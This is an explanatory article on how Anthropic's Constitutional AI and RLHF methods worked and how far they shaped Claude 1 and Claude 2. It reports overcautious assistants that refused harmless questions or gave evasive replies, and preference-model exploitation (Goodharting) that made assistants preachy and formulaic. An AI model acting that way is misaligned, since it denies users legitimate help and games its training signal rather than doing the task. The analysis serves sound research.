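# Constitutional AI and AI feedback in the training of Claude 1 and Claude 2

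## Claude in 2023 and how chat assistants were trained

Claude is a family of AI assistants from Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021. Each Claude model is a large language model, a program that produces text a small piece at a time, which Anthropic has trained further to answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for part of that further training. The company writes a list of principles, called the constitution. An AI model uses these principles to criticise and rewrite an assistant's responses and to choose the less harmful of two responses, a choice people made in Anthropic's earlier work.

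*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described the method in December 2022 and reported tests on research models. Three months later Anthropic began offering Claude to businesses, and during 2023 it said publicly that it trained Claude with Constitutional AI. The name alone doesn't show how closely Claude's training followed the paper, because a company can keep a method's name while changing its principles, bringing back human judgements or adding other kinds of training. Anthropic also published far more about the research models than about Claude.

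The main dates are these:

- December 2022: Anthropic's researchers publish the Constitutional AI paper.
- 14 March 2023: Anthropic launches Claude and Claude Instant, a cheaper and faster model, after some months of closed testing with companies such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo.
- 9 May 2023: Anthropic publishes the constitution it uses for Claude.
- 11 July 2023: Anthropic releases Claude 2 and opens a public test version of its chat site to anyone in the United States and Britain.
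- 17 October 2023: Anthropic and a partner organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, report an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans supplied principles and Anthropic trained a model on them.

Anthropic's two launch announcements contain little about Constitutional AI. *Introducing Claude* (2023) does not mention the method by name, and states only that Claude was based on Anthropic's research into "training helpful, honest, and harmless AI systems". Journalists still made the connection. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* reported that an AI had optimised Claude's answers according to a constitution, but the Anthropic tweet reproduced there dates from December 2022, before Claude was on sale. *Claude 2*, published in July 2023, credits "a variety of safety techniques" and links to further reading without naming any of the techniques.

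Anthropic was more explicit elsewhere. A policy memo of April 2023, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, explains the method to lay readers and quotes one principle from the research. A footnote warns that the research principles are not the set that Anthropic uses for Claude. So at least one difference between the research and the product was on record within weeks of the launch. In October, in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company wrote that Claude relied at that time on a constitution that its own employees had curated. And in January 2026, when it replaced the list of principles with a long document of a different kind, Anthropic dated its first training of Claude models with Constitutional AI to 2023 and added that its approach had "evolved significantly" since. (Partner companies were testing Claude for months before March 2023, so this dating leaves some doubt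 about how Anthropic trained the earliest test versions.)

These statements are hard to weigh without knowing what Constitutional AI changed. Most of the procedure was older, and Anthropic had published a description of it eight months before the Constitutional AI paper.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and human feedback

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting what comes next. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage fluently, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text.

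Fine-tuning is any training after that on a smaller body of material chosen by the developer. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good responses and the model learns to imitate them. This works, but somebody has to produce the examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes less human effort, because people only have to judge which of two responses written by a model is better. In its April 2023 memo, Anthropic called RLHF the industry standard.

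*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) describes Anthropic's version of the procedure, which has three steps. The largest model had 52 billion parameters.

The first step is to collect comparisons. Anthropic hired crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the rest through the freelancing site Upwork, to hold conversations with its models. At each turn the worker chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from there. Anthropic collected two datasets this way. For helpfulness, workers asked for advice or set the model a task, and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they did red teaming, which meant trying to provoke the model into producing something harmful, such as a plan for a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response. The other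 response then counted as the better one. In total, Anthropic collected roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

Anthropic did not define either quality in detail for the workers and let them rely on intuition. When the researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Any values the finished assistant learned came from many thousands of such choices, which would be hard for anyone to read through and summarize.

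In the second step the comparisons become training data for another model, the preference model. It takes a conversation and a response and returns a single number, and training pushes that number up for the responses people preferred. The gap between two scores translates into a prediction about people. If the preference model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

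$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher, about 73% of people should choose it, or one person should choose it 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning is the third step. The assistant writes a response to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and the score serves as a reward: the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Then it does the same with the next prompt. Bai and colleagues used about 137,000 prompts from their collected data and another 369,000 that a language model had written. They also subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with:

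$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference model's score, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. They set $\lambda$ at 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1 points, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

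By this third step, people no longer judge the responses. The assistant is trained against a model's predictions of what people would prefer, and those predictions can be wrong in ways that training will exploit. To see how soon this happens, the researchers split their comparisons into halves, trained a separate preference model on each, and used one as the reward and the other as an independent check. The two models' scores agreed until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the scores from the model used as the reward were consistently higher than those from the check, which suggests that the assistant was getting better at raising that one model's scores and at little else.

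The reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI changes little in the second and third steps except who makes some of the comparisons. People still compare responses for helpfulness, but an AI model compares them for harmlessness, using a list of principles. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

### Elo scores

Anthropic reported most of its results on these assistants as Elo scores, a rating system that chess players will know. Crowdworkers talk to two models at once and pick the better response at each turn. From the record of wins the researchers work out a rating for each model, such that the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. For models A and B with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

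$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose A is 100 points ahead. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so people should prefer A's response in about 64% of comparisons. A 200-point lead gives 76%. Adding the same number to every rating doesn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the differences between ratings. The preference model's scores measure the same thing in different units, and one point of preference score equals about 174 Elo points.

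Modest gaps in Elo are therefore modest in practice too. Bai and colleagues had professional writers compose model answers, and crowdworkers preferred the trained assistant's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of some 49 points. (The researchers themselves advised caution about this result, which came from a test where nobody was trying to trip the assistant up.)

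Harmlessness scores from the two papers cannot be compared, because an Elo score also depends on what the judges were told to look for, and Anthropic changed its instructions between the papers. In the tests for the December 2022 paper, workers who found two responses equally harmless were told to prefer the one that explained itself over the one that was evasive. Earlier workers had no such instruction. Bai and colleagues think this is why an assistant trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless scored much closer together on harmlessness in December than in April.

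### The evasive assistant of April 2022

That change of instructions was a response to a fault in the earlier assistant. Anthropic had trained a helpful-only model, which learned only from comparisons of helpfulness and was useful but easy to lead into harm. A second model learned from comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was much less harmful, but it tended to shut conversations down.

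Helpfulness and harmlessness inevitably conflict in some cases, such as when a user asks for help with a burglary. A preference model trained mainly on comparisons for one aim did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other, usually giving the higher score to the response people had rated worse. Preference models trained on a mixture could learn both aims, and larger ones did so more easily. But problems arose during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues found that, at an earlier stage of the project, many of their assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

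The researchers' explanation is that harmlessness, as they had measured it, was too easy to achieve. To score very well on a hostile prompt, an assistant probably only had to say something like "I can't answer that." This requires telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but no tact or knowledge of the subject. Helpfulness is more open-ended. When the researchers tracked the two scores separately during training, they found that harmlessness had reached the extreme upper end of the human data while helpfulness was in the ordinary range, so training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

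The way Anthropic had collected the harmlessness data made this worse. Workers chose the more harmful response at each turn, and the conversation continued from that choice, so the exchanges grew steadily more harmful. The data therefore had many examples of what to avoid but, beyond the first turn, very few of how a thoughtful assistant might handle a harmful request, for instance by explaining what was wrong with it or trying to talk the person out of it. The researchers called the assistant they wanted a "hostage negotiator".

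In the December paper, Bai and colleagues described the same fault from the user's side. The assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable query it could get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of the conversation. An evasive response here is a refusal that closes off the subject without explaining the objection. They attributed the problem to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasiveness when the prompt was harmful. That explanation is true but incomplete, because the workers were following their instructions, which didn't ask them to prefer a refusal with reasons to one without. If responses are judged only on harm, few will rate better than a flat refusal. The December paper acknowledges this, and adds in a footnote that the practice of choosing the more harmful response may also have contributed.

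If the instructions to workers caused the problem, better instructions might have fixed it without Constitutional AI. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues planned to change the instructions. As a stopgap, they raised the share of helpfulness prompts in training, which partly solved the problem. For the longer term, they hoped to have workers pick the best response to a harmful request instead of the worst. They had already tried something similar in early versions of the experiment, and some workers had found it confusing to provoke a model into bad behaviour while rewarding it for good behaviour.

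By December the researchers had replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a language model's. They still needed an assistant trained on human labels for comparison, and they trained it on harmlessness data from the earlier period, which they acknowledged had probably taught its preference model to reward evasiveness. The human-feedback assistant in the Constitutional AI paper therefore has the same fault, and its judges were told to mark evasive answers down. The comparison doesn't show how an assistant trained on human labels collected under the new instructions would have done.

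## The 2022 research method, step by step

Constitutional AI has two stages. In the supervised stage, a model rewrites its own harmful answers, and a second model learns to imitate the rewritten ones. In the reinforcement learning stage, an AI model compares pairs of answers for harmlessness, and training then continues much as it had in April 2022. Bai and colleagues hoped this design would produce an assistant that explains its refusals. They also wanted training goals that were short enough for anyone to read and that could be changed without paying people to label a new dataset. They worried that AI systems might eventually outperform the people who supervise them, so they cut human input on questions of harm "to an extreme" to learn how much of the supervising an AI model could do.

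The method still used human feedback for helpfulness. It starts from the helpful-only model, an assistant Anthropic had already trained with ordinary RLHF on human comparisons. That model follows instructions well, including instructions to criticise and rewrite a text. It will also help with nearly anything, so it produces plenty of harmful answers to rewrite.

### Critique and revision

The supervised stage begins with red-team prompts, which are messages people had written to provoke a model into doing harm. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful-only model agrees and recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which the researchers made up. They then add a critique request, which asks the model to identify ways its last answer was harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, among other faults. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi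 invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers then add a revision request, which asks the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In its new answer, the model strongly advises against the hacking and says it could get the user into legal trouble.

Each principle pairs a critique request with a matching revision request. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of these pairs, many of them very similar, and drew one at random for each revision. A revised answer has the same form as the original, so the model can critique and revise it again using a newly drawn principle. The researchers ran this procedure four times for every prompt.

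A longer example in the paper's appendix shows more clearly what four rounds do. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the helpful-only model suggests going at a busy time and taking small items. After one round, the answer advises against theft and mentions food banks. In the second critique, the model describes this answer as perfect, and the second revision hardly changes it. In the fourth, the model writes that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although no child appears in the conversation. The principle drawn at random for that round was presumably the one about suitability for children, and the final answer leaves out the law.

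The model sometimes lost track of its task and wrote a critique where it should have written a revision. To prevent this, the researchers placed worked examples ahead of the request. In two of the examples the original answer is already good and the revision repeats it unchanged, which gives the model a precedent for leaving a good answer alone. (The examples were not flawless. In one, the sample critique states that arson "should be condoned".)

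The researchers then joined each red-team prompt directly to its revised answers, leaving out the principles and critiques, and fine-tuned a model on the resulting text. In the wifi example, the refusal and its reasons immediately follow the question. A model trained this way has learned to produce, without consulting a constitution, the kind of answer that another model wrote when prompted with the principles.

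For this step, Bai and colleagues started with a pretrained model rather than the helpful-only model that had written the revisions. Training it only on red-team prompts might have taught it little except how to decline, so they also included the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests.

People had written 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a pretrained language model generated another 140,335 from a handful of examples. With four revisions for each of these 182,831 prompts, there were about 731,000 revised answers. People also wrote all 135,296 helpfulness prompts, each of which had two sampled answers, for a total of about 271,000. It is unclear how many of the revised answers were used for fine-tuning, because Bai and colleagues say in their introduction that they used the final revisions, but in their methods section that they used the revisions from every round. Revised answers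 would make up about 40% of the training examples under the first description and about 73% under the second.

The supervised stage was optional, but it shortened the reinforcement learning that followed. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model actually produces, so if the starting model almost never writes a considered refusal, it can take a long time for one to appear and be rewarded. The supervised stage first shifts the model's usual answers toward the kind the researchers want.

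### What the critiques and the principles contributed

Bai and colleagues tested parts of this procedure separately, scoring the revisions with preference models trained entirely on human comparisons. Human harmlessness labels were therefore still used for measurement, though not to train the new assistant. With each further revision, the harmlessness score rose and the helpfulness score fell. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later improvements were harder to see. They also warned that preference scores become less reliable at higher values.

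The researchers then tried skipping the critique and asking for a revision directly. Small models did worse without the critique. For large models, skipping it made no noticeable difference, although revisions with critiques always scored slightly higher. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still usually less harmful than the original responses.

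The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. This is a weak argument, at least for the largest models. If a model revises an answer about equally well with a mistaken critique or with none, the critique does not reliably explain the revision.

The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues expected a larger set to make the answers more varied, and so give reinforcement learning a wider range to draw on, but they did not measure variety. An average harmlessness score could easily miss a principle that changed the answers to only one kind of question. Still, the result suggests that a general request to remove harmful content produced most of the improvement, and that the model's idea of what counts as harmful came largely from earlier training. The experiments are good evidence that critique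 and revision reduce harm, but much weaker evidence that adding a particular principle produces a particular behaviour, which is what people tend to assume when they hear that an AI model has a constitution.

### An AI model as the judge

Judges found the model from the supervised stage less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than the assistant trained with RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also found it less helpful than either. Most of the improvement came from the second stage, where an AI model replaces human labelers in comparing responses for harmlessness.

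Before relying on such comparisons, the researchers checked whether language models could make them. In 2021 Anthropic's researchers had written 221 pairs of answers and ranked the answers in each pair for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By late 2022 models picked the better answer well over 90% of the time, so the team wrote 217 harder pairs, most of them subtle tests of harmlessness. In some, the worse answer was evasive. On all 438 pairs, large pretrained models that wrote out their reasoning first came fairly close to a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Bai and colleagues concluded from the trend that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the human-trained preference model. But Anthropic's researchers had decided which answers were better, so the test measured agreement with them, not with the public or users.

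For each comparison, the model from the supervised stage writes two answers to a red-team prompt. The researchers put these into a multiple-choice question for a separate feedback model, usually a pretrained language model with no assistant training. The question contains the conversation so far, one principle, and the two answers marked (A) and (B), and it ends with the unfinished sentence "The answer is:". Solved examples of the same task come before the question.

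This stage uses a second set of 16 principles, again drawn at random, with one for each comparison. One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers judged that using many principles, instead of one for all the labels, made the preference model's behaviour notably more robust. In the revision stage, by contrast, extra principles made no measurable difference to harmlessness.

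### From two log-probabilities to a label

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers did not need the feedback model to write out an answer. They read off how likely it was to continue with A and how likely with B, expressed as natural logarithms, and rescaled the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the log-probabilities, the label is

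$$p_A = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}}$$

Suppose the feedback model gives A a log-probability of −0.4 and B one of −1.6. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.13 belongs to continuations that are neither A nor B. Rescaling gives

$$p_A = \frac{0.67}{0.67 + 0.20} \approx 0.77$$

This is a soft label. It records that A is probably the less harmful answer, and how much probability the feedback model assigns to it. A hard label would round that probability up to 1 and lose the model's degree of confidence.

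The preference model then learns from the label. Bai and colleagues do not write out the formula for this step, but the standard one for soft labels is the cross-entropy loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$L = -\,p_A \log P(A > B) \;-\; (1 - p_A) \log P(B > A)$$

Here $P(A > B)$ is the preference model's prediction, calculated from the gap between its two scores with the formula used in RLHF. With a hard label of 1, the second term disappears and the loss becomes $\log(1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A})$. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives this version for Anthropic's earlier preference models.

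The loss is smallest when the prediction equals the label, so every label implies a particular gap between the scores of the two answers. The table gives the gap for the worked example under three treatments. The last, clamping, moves any label outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range.

| Treatment | Label for A | Score gap with the smallest loss | The same gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
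| Soft | 0.77 | 1.2 | about 209 |
| Hard | 1 | no limit | no limit |
| Clamped to 40–60% | 0.60 | 0.41 | about 70 |

The hard label sets no limit on the gap between the two scores, because a prediction of exactly 1 would require an infinite gap. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, point out that this encourages overfitting, because the preference model can always lower its loss by pushing the scores further apart, even when one answer is barely better than the other. The assistant is then trained on those exaggerated scores.

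Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, and they suspected that calibration was the reason. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 77% chance are right about 77% of the time. The feedback model was reasonably well calibrated on the researchers' own test questions.

### Reasoning before the choice

A second version of the method uses chain-of-thought prompting. After the question, the feedback model receives the cue "Let's think step-by-step", writes a short argument about the two answers, and then picks one. The researchers used the helpful-only model as the feedback model in this version because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model.

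The reasoning made the model's choices more accurate but its probabilities less reliable. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually written which answer is better, so the probability it assigns to A is close to 0 or 1. That near-certainty reflects only consistency with what the model has just written, and a second attempt might well have favored the other answer.

A label of 0.99 trains the preference model to score two responses 4.6 points apart, equivalent to 800 Elo points, even though the choice between them may have been close. When the researchers used such labels unchanged, the assistants learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers could have sampled several arguments for each comparison and averaged the results, which had given a small gain on the 438 test questions, but this multiplies the computation needed for each label. They clamped the labels instead. A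 range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results.

With that setting, nearly every chain-of-thought label becomes 0.40 or 0.60, so the preference model learns which answer the judge chose but almost nothing about the judge's confidence. It is odd that discarding so much information would improve an assistant, and the only explanation Bai and colleagues offer is the poor calibration. They chose the range by trying a few and keeping the best.

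Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning first has since become the more common arrangement. He also gives a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Two crowdworkers may disagree about a pair of answers for no particular reason, but many such differences cancel out over thousands of comparisons. A feedback model that slightly favours a soothing tone will do so consistently, and the preference model will learn the same bias.

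### Training on the mixture

The feedback model made one comparison for each red-team prompt, which produced 182,831 harmlessness labels. The researchers mixed these with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by crowdworkers and trained a single preference model on both. About 57% of the comparisons therefore came from an AI model.

Reinforcement learning then followed the same method as the April work, with the same settings. The assistant started as the model from the supervised stage, which had also written the pairs of answers that the feedback model compared. This was a deliberate choice so that, at least early in training, the preference model would score answers similar to those it had learned from. The prompts included all those from the supervised stage plus nearly a million more generated by a model, totaling about 674,000 red-team prompts and 610,000 requests for help.

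### Results at 52 billion parameters

For comparison, Bai and colleagues used RLHF to train a helpful-only assistant and a helpful-and-harmless one on the same prompts as the Constitutional AI assistants. Crowdworkers then made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models from different points in training and of different sizes.

The Elo scores appear in the paper only as graphs. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, published approximate values for them in *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*:

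| Assistant | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 120 | 110 |
| RLHF, helpful and harmless | 0 | 100 |
| RLHF, helpful-only | −50 | 145 |

On these figures, judges asked about harmlessness would prefer the Constitutional AI assistant to the helpful-and-harmless one about 67% of the time, and to the helpful-only one about 73% of the time. If asked about helpfulness, they would prefer it to the helpful-and-harmless assistant 51% of the time and to the helpful-only one 45% of the time. The version trained with chain-of-thought labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version trained without them.

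In its policy memo of April 2023, Anthropic presented the graph as a "Pareto improvement", meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other, and described the new assistant as both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF. The graph shows a clear gain in harmlessness, but the gain in helpfulness is about ten Elo points, which is close to a tie, and the helpful-only assistant, also trained with RLHF, remained the most helpful of the three. A commenter on the post *Paper: Constitutional AI* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, raised the related objection that the abstract describes a "harmless but nonevasive" assistant, whereas Elo scores can only show that one assistant is less harmful or less evasive than another.

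A bigger problem is that the harmlessness scores also reflected how evasive the answers were. The judges were told to count evasiveness against an answer, and the older human labels had probably taught the RLHF assistant to be evasive.

A second measurement in the paper makes the effect visible. In earlier red-teaming work, crowdworkers had rated from 0 to 4 how well they succeeded in getting a model to say something harmful. Bai and colleagues trained a language model to predict these ratings and applied it to the assistants' responses to 64 red-team prompts, with 256 responses per prompt. A flat refusal should get a low rating, because the worker has got nothing harmful out of the model. By this measure, the helpful-and-harmless RLHF assistant became steadily less harmful during training, even though its harmlessness Elo fell over the later part.

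The researchers' explanation, which fits both results, is that the assistant was growing more evasive and the judges marked it down for this. The comparison is rough because the ratings are only predictions and different workers may have used the scale differently. Still, the comparison means that a harmlessness Elo score in this paper combines how much harm an answer does with how well the assistant explains itself, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. The Constitutional AI assistants also became less harmful on the 0-to-4 scale during training, so the method did reduce harm, but the size of its lead over human feedback is much less certain.

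The assistants also differed in their starting points. The RLHF assistants began reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, while the Constitutional AI assistants began from one that had already been through critique and revision. Workers from the data company Surge AI judged the final tests, whereas the training labels came from Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The source of the labels was only one of several differences between the two training methods the experiment compared. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) noted that the Constitutional AI paper had not directly compared human with AI feedback, and ran such a comparison at Google.

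### Less evasion, more boilerplate

The sample answers clearly show the drop in evasiveness. When asked for the best career path for a woman, the RLHF assistant said it could not respond. The Constitutional AI assistant recommended any career she was passionate about and mentioned flexibility and work-life balance. That answer is bland, but the question was harmless and deserved a reply. Bai and colleagues report that their new assistants were "virtually never evasive", although they give no count.

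When trained for too long, some assistants developed a different fault. They became overly harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or attached the same comforting phrases to most of their answers. In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races, and the assistant firmly rejects the idea, then assures the user that they are valued and worthy exactly as they are. The researchers call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The preference model had evidently learned to give high scores to warmth and moral disapproval, and reinforcement learning made the assistants produce more and more of both.

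Traces of this remain in the samples the paper presents as typical of the method. The phrase "I'm here to support you" appears in at least four of them, including the answer about stealing from a grocery store. A user who asks whether Asians can be trusted gets a lecture on stereotypes and is advised to consider therapy. That advice was also a stock reply of the over-cautious assistants of early 2022.

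Bai and colleagues describe three changes that seemed to help: softer labels, a wider range of principles, and new wording in some principles that told the feedback model to avoid preachy or overly accusatory responses. They judged the results by reading samples and did not measure them. The rewording is still the paper's clearest example of the advantage they claimed for written principles. The researchers edited a few sentences and ran the labelling again, whereas correcting a tone that users dislike with human labels means writing new instructions for workers and collecting thousands of new comparisons.

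### Where human feedback remained

People contributed more to the method than the list of rules that the paper's abstract calls "the only human oversight". They supplied every helpfulness label in the preference model's training data, as well as the labels used to train the helpful-only model. That model wrote the first answers, the critiques, the revisions and the ordinary helpful samples, and in the chain-of-thought version it was also the judge. The abstract's description is accurate for deciding which answers are harmful, if one also counts the worked examples that the researchers gave the feedback model.

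The AI harmlessness labels also had some influence on helpfulness, because several of the principles for comparing answers included helpfulness or honesty as well as harmlessness. No human harmlessness labels were used to train the new assistants.

Bai and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left out human harmlessness labels to demonstrate the technique, and that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both aims. A company training a commercial assistant would not have that reason to leave out human harmlessness labels.

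The researchers acknowledged that the method still depended on people, and said they aimed to make human supervision more efficient, not to remove it. They also warned that needing less supervision makes it easier to deliberately build an assistant that behaves badly, and that a developer who no longer needs people to compare answers may release a model that few people have observed. They expected that a pretrained model with extensive prompting could learn to be helpful without any human feedback, but left testing this to future work.

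## Three readings of what Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has never published a paper on how it trained Claude 1 or Claude 2. Its main public accounts from 2023 are a blog post in May presenting the principles it used for Claude, and a model card in July. (A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, training data and test results.) Neither describes the training procedure in much detail, so readers could draw three different conclusions from them.

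One reading, which can be called the published-method reading, is that Anthropic applied the method of the December 2022 paper and changed only the list of principles. The mixture reading is that Constitutional AI was one of several kinds of training Anthropic used, including RLHF. The open-record reading is that Anthropic disclosed too little for outsiders to decide between the other two.

### The published method with a longer list

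The published-method reading rests mainly on the May post, *Claude's Constitution*. The post describes Claude as "trained with Constitutional AI" and refers readers to the December 2022 paper for the process. Its short outline of the two stages matches the paper, including the use of AI feedback instead of human feedback to choose the more harmless response. Claude was already on sale when Anthropic wrote this, and Anthropic would have had little reason to refer readers to the paper if it had rebuilt the procedure since December.

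In a footnote to its April policy memo, Anthropic cautioned that the research principles were not the ones it used for Claude. It mentioned no change of procedure there, though a company careful enough to point out the different principles could have done so. In October, Anthropic contrasted its "in-house constitution" with one drafted by the public, and reported that it had trained a new model on the public's version using Constitutional AI. This fits a settled procedure that Anthropic can rerun with a different list of principles.

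Some press coverage went further than the evidence. Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs*, written in response to the May post, has the subtitle "Who needs a human in the training loop?" and contrasts Claude with chatbots that rely on people for quality control in training. The suggestion that Claude's training did without people would be wrong even for the research models, which learned helpfulness from people's comparisons. The more careful version of the reading is only that an AI model, not a person, supplied the labels for harm.

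Even that goes beyond what Anthropic wrote. A model "trained with Constitutional AI" could also have been trained with other methods, and an explanation for the general public can leave out further steps without being false. Citing the paper would be just as appropriate if Anthropic had used both of the paper's stages and then added others.

Outsiders who fill the gaps from the research papers can also end up with precise guesses. *Anthropic Claude* (2023), a risk profile of Claude 2 by the AI governance software company Credo AI, estimates the computation and electricity used in training, neither of which Anthropic had published. It starts from a 52-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's papers and calculates about $2.55 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. It then compares this with published figures for a Meta model and concludes that Claude's development consumed roughly 1.3 gigawatt-hours.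 Both estimates assume that Claude was the same size as the research model, but Anthropic had not disclosed Claude's size.

### One kind of training among several

In the July model card, Anthropic calls Claude 2 a "continuous evolution" from its early helpful and harmless assistants, which it trained with RLHF and described in April 2022. It refers readers to separate papers for RLHF and for Constitutional AI. On the mixture reading, this is what one would expect if Anthropic had kept RLHF and added Constitutional AI.

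The card's account of the training data is better evidence. In the passage Credo AI quotes, Anthropic lists publicly available information from the internet, datasets licensed from other businesses, and data that users share or crowd workers provide. An undated Anthropic privacy policy gives the same sources. The data for Claude 2 ended in early 2023, and about 10% of it was not in English. Anthropic then writes, "Some of the human feedback data used to finetune Claude was made public", referring to the data released with its research on RLHF and red teaming.

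That sentence is about Claude rather than a research model. It shows that human judgements were used in fine-tuning the product, so AI feedback had not entirely replaced human feedback.

Credo AI took the mixture view, writing that Anthropic rewarded the model for following principles "as defined by a combination of human annotations and AI annotations". Anthropic's descriptions also suggest a mixture. In an April 2023 memo, Anthropic wrote that Constitutional AI "partly replaces" RLHF. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* states that the next generation of models, "like its predecessors", used various training methods, including Constitutional AI. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, Anthropic listed human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits together.

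This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the published method itself included human feedback for helpfulness. Anthropic could have followed the paper exactly and still truthfully written that it had used human feedback and Constitutional AI, or that the result had evolved from its earlier assistants.

The mixture reading is a real alternative only if it includes a further claim. One possibility is that people labelled harm as well as helpfulness. In the sentence about human feedback data, Anthropic does not specify what people were judging, so this could be true. The other possibility is that Anthropic added kinds of training that are not in the paper. The phrase "various training methods" in the Claude 3 card is compatible with that, but it is so broad that it could cover pretraining. The character training mentioned for Claude 4 is not evidence about Claude 1 or Claude 2, because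 Anthropic first added it with Claude 3, in 2024.

Anthropic wrote the May post two months before Claude 2 was released, while the July card is mainly about Claude 2. The published-method reading could therefore, in principle, be right about the model on sale in May, and the mixture reading right about Claude 2. The phrase "continuous evolution" makes a sharp break between the two models unlikely, but it is consistent with a gradual change.

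### Too little on the record

The open-record reading also begins with the model card. Anthropic writes there that the card is "not intended to be a scientific paper", and leaves most of the technical explanation to its earlier research. Credo AI, summarising the card, reported that Anthropic had "largely" designed Claude according to the descriptions in those papers, but did not list the exceptions. Readers who want to know about the product therefore have to rely on papers about research models, and Anthropic's papers on RLHF and Constitutional AI both predate Claude's launch.

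Credo AI itself warned that the final Claude model "likely differs in critical ways" from the models in the research. It noted that Claude 2 performed much better than the models in research papers going back to 2021, but this is weak evidence because a larger model, or one with better pretraining data, could perform better after the same fine-tuning. More usefully, it observed that Anthropic periodically updated the Claude service to prevent misuse, and that these updates may have included small changes to the model. If they did, there may be no single training procedure to compare with the paper.

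Anthropic had set itself a fairly high standard for model cards. Its *Model reporting and information sharing* describes them as a way to share information about training data, among other things, and states that such disclosures "allow oversight into a model's development". Independent researchers checked how much Anthropic had disclosed.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten companies on what they had made public about their main foundation models, which are large, general models that other companies build products on. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 32 cover the resources and methods used to build a model, 33 the model itself, and 35 its distribution and use. For Anthropic, they examined Claude 2.

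Two researchers independently scored each company using information that was public by 15 September 2023, which included both the May post and the model card. They agreed on 85.2% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had two weeks to contest its scores by pointing to public information, so Anthropic could point the researchers to any account of Claude's training that they had overlooked. Anthropic was one of eight companies that contested their scores. On average, these companies challenged 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points.

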